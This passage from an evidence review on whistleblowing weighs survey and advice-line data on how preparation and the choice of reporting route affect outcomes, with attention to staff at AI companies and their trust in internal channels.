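No published study appears to isolate the separate effects of keeping records, talking informally first or getting legal advice. The evidence on each is indirect.

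Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich found that no callers who first went to a specialist channel, such as a compliance team or a hotline, mentioned being dismissed. They suggested that this route leaves a clearer paper trail and that employers may hold back for fear of a lawsuit. That is plausible, but the reported percentages are consistent with a group of as few as six people. Most callers in the group described subtler punishment, such as exclusion or blocked access to information.

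The main reason to keep records is therefore their value as evidence in a retaliation claim, and even good evidence may not be enough to win. According to Chambers, only 12% of British whistleblowing claims from 2011 to 2013 succeeded at an employment tribunal. Researchers could use such judgments to check whether claimants with notes made at the time won more often, though this would miss cases that employers settled because the notes were good.

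*Informal talks.* About half of the NHS staff who had raised a concern began with an informal word to their line manager. Lewis and Vandekerckhove don't compare their outcomes with those of people who began another way. The advice-line figures slightly favour starting with the line manager:

| First person the caller told | Management supported the caller | Employer dismissed the caller |
|---|---|---|
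| Line manager | 11% | 24% |
| Higher manager | 4% | 32% |

These percentages cover only callers who described a response. People who go straight to a higher manager may have a more serious concern, or one about their own boss, so the difference may have nothing to do with whom they told.

An informal talk can also go badly. A management coach interviewed for the NHS research described managers who respond to an unwelcome concern by finding performance problems they had never mentioned. By the time the employee reports the concern formally, colleagues already see them as a troublemaker.

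Most of the whistleblowers interviewed for Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, a study of the British system, said they hadn't known their rights when they spoke up. Those who did know generally found the government's guidance confusing. These interviews show that few people prepare by learning their rights, but not what difference it would make if more did.

### Is it riskier to report inside first?

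AIWI cites two figures that often come up in this debate. About three quarters of SEC award winners had first reported internally, and more than 90% of federal retaliation cases against companies involved internal reporters.

The SEC figure shows that someone who reports internally can still win an award later. It doesn't show that internal reporting works, because it covers only cases in which the SEC still had something to punish and leaves out every case that a company fixed before anyone contacted the SEC. Three quarters may even be a low share. In the British advice-line study, 91% of first attempts were internal, and among NHS trust staff nearly 97% were. If American employees behave similarly, people who went straight to the SEC are over-represented among the winners, though the British samples contain few cases of securities fraud.

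The 90% figure mostly reflects how many people report internally, as a numerical example shows. Suppose 1,000 employees report something, 950 to their employer and 50 straight to a regulator:

| Assumption | Retaliation among the 950 | Retaliation among the 50 | Internal share of all retaliation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are equally risky | 95 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 95% |
| The regulator is the riskier route | 95 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 90.5% |
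| The employer is the riskier route | 190 (20%) | 5 (10%) | 97.4% |

Internal reporters make up more than 90% of the cases in all three rows, including the one where going to the regulator is twice as risky.

Internal reporting could still be riskier, because an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify, and a regulator may be able to keep a name confidential. There is a hint of this in the advice-line study, where none of the callers who went to a regulator first and described a response mentioned dismissal or formal punishment. But the reported percentages are consistent with a group of only seven people, all of whom described informal punishment or blocked resources. Among callers who went to a regulator on their second attempt, 16% had lost their job and 54% had faced formal punishment such as suspension or demotion, compared with 28% and 25% of those who went to their line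 manager on the second attempt. By that stage, the employer usually knew who had raised the concern, whichever route the person chose next.

AIWI has now collected 6 named and 16 anonymous AI cases, and says that most began with an internal report. This collection can't settle the question either, because cases rarely become public when an internal report resolves the concern.

In a draft paper, Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines were reported to regulators more often. So a company that encourages staff to speak up internally needn't expect more of them to take concerns outside the company.

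An employee at an AI company probably shouldn't choose a route based on either percentage. It matters more whether the manager is involved in the problem, whether the law protects a report to the chosen recipient, and whether anyone outside the company could act before the launch. If the concern is about a lawful decision, there may be no regulator with the power to stop it.

### Do AI staff know and trust their channels?

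No published survey appears to show what share of AI company staff know about or trust their employer's reporting channels. AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey, and plans to publish a report that won't compare or rank the companies. This may make people more willing to answer honestly, since their answers can't help or hurt their employer's reputation. But a researcher at one company won't be able to learn from the report whether colleagues there trust the hotline. Staff who worry about safety or already follow AIWI's work may also be more likely to take part.

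Until the results appear, the main evidence is AIWI's interviews with insiders, many of whom didn't know or trust their company's system. *Call on AI Companies* reports that one expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using the official channels. That fear matches the accounts of the few advice-line callers who had gone first to a specialist channel.

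The NHS surveys suggest that ignorance of the channels may not be the biggest obstacle. Three quarters of trust staff and 69% of primary care staff knew that their employer had a procedure. Those who had never raised a concern gave these reasons:

| Reason for never raising a concern | Trust staff | Primary care staff |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a concern | 56.5% | 68.8% |
| Had one but didn't trust the system | 17.9% | 7.5% |
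| Had one but feared victimisation | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Had one but didn't know how to raise it | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Other | 5.5% | 5.0% |

In the hospital trusts, more than three times as many people stayed silent out of distrust as because they didn't know what to do. In primary care, where many people work in small practices, the two reasons were about equally common. A large AI company is probably more like a hospital trust than a small practice. If so, publishing the policy will help some staff, but the company would gain more by showing them what happened to earlier reports.

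### How strong is the evidence for each kind of preparation?

The ratings below describe how well research supports the claim that each step improves the outcome. Whether a step is worth taking also depends on how much time and money it requires. An employee can reasonably send a five-minute email on weak evidence, but a company should want better evidence before it pays for a two-year training programme.

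| Preparation | Best available evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs and promotes a hotline | Stubben and Welch: more reports went with fewer lawsuits and fines, but good management could explain both | Moderate for lawsuits and fines; none for AI safety |
| Employee learns and follows the procedure | Lewis and Vandekerckhove: better outcomes in two large surveys whose respondents chose to take part | Weak, but favourable |
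| Employee gets advice before speaking up | Public Concern at Work: better outcomes among its own callers, with figures that don't agree | Weak, but favourable |
| Employee talks informally to the manager first | Advice-line cases that slightly favour line managers over higher managers | Very weak |
| Employee keeps contemporaneous records | Legal rules on proof; no study of outcomes | Untested |
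| Employee learns what the law protects | Grant Thornton: most whistleblowers hadn't known their rights; no comparison with those who had | Untested |
| Staff attend a short workshop on speaking up | Small randomised trials in hospitals, mostly in simulations | Moderate evidence of little or no effect |
| Managers hold regular one-to-one meetings or share criticism of themselves | Randomised trials in which psychological safety rose | Moderate for feeling safe; none for how concerns end |
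| Managers assess the risk of retaliation when a concern arrives | Brown's research, as IBAC reports it | Weak, but favourable |
| Team agrees launch criteria, a decision log and a right to escalate | Experience at the NRC and NASA; no comparison with teams that lack them | Untested |
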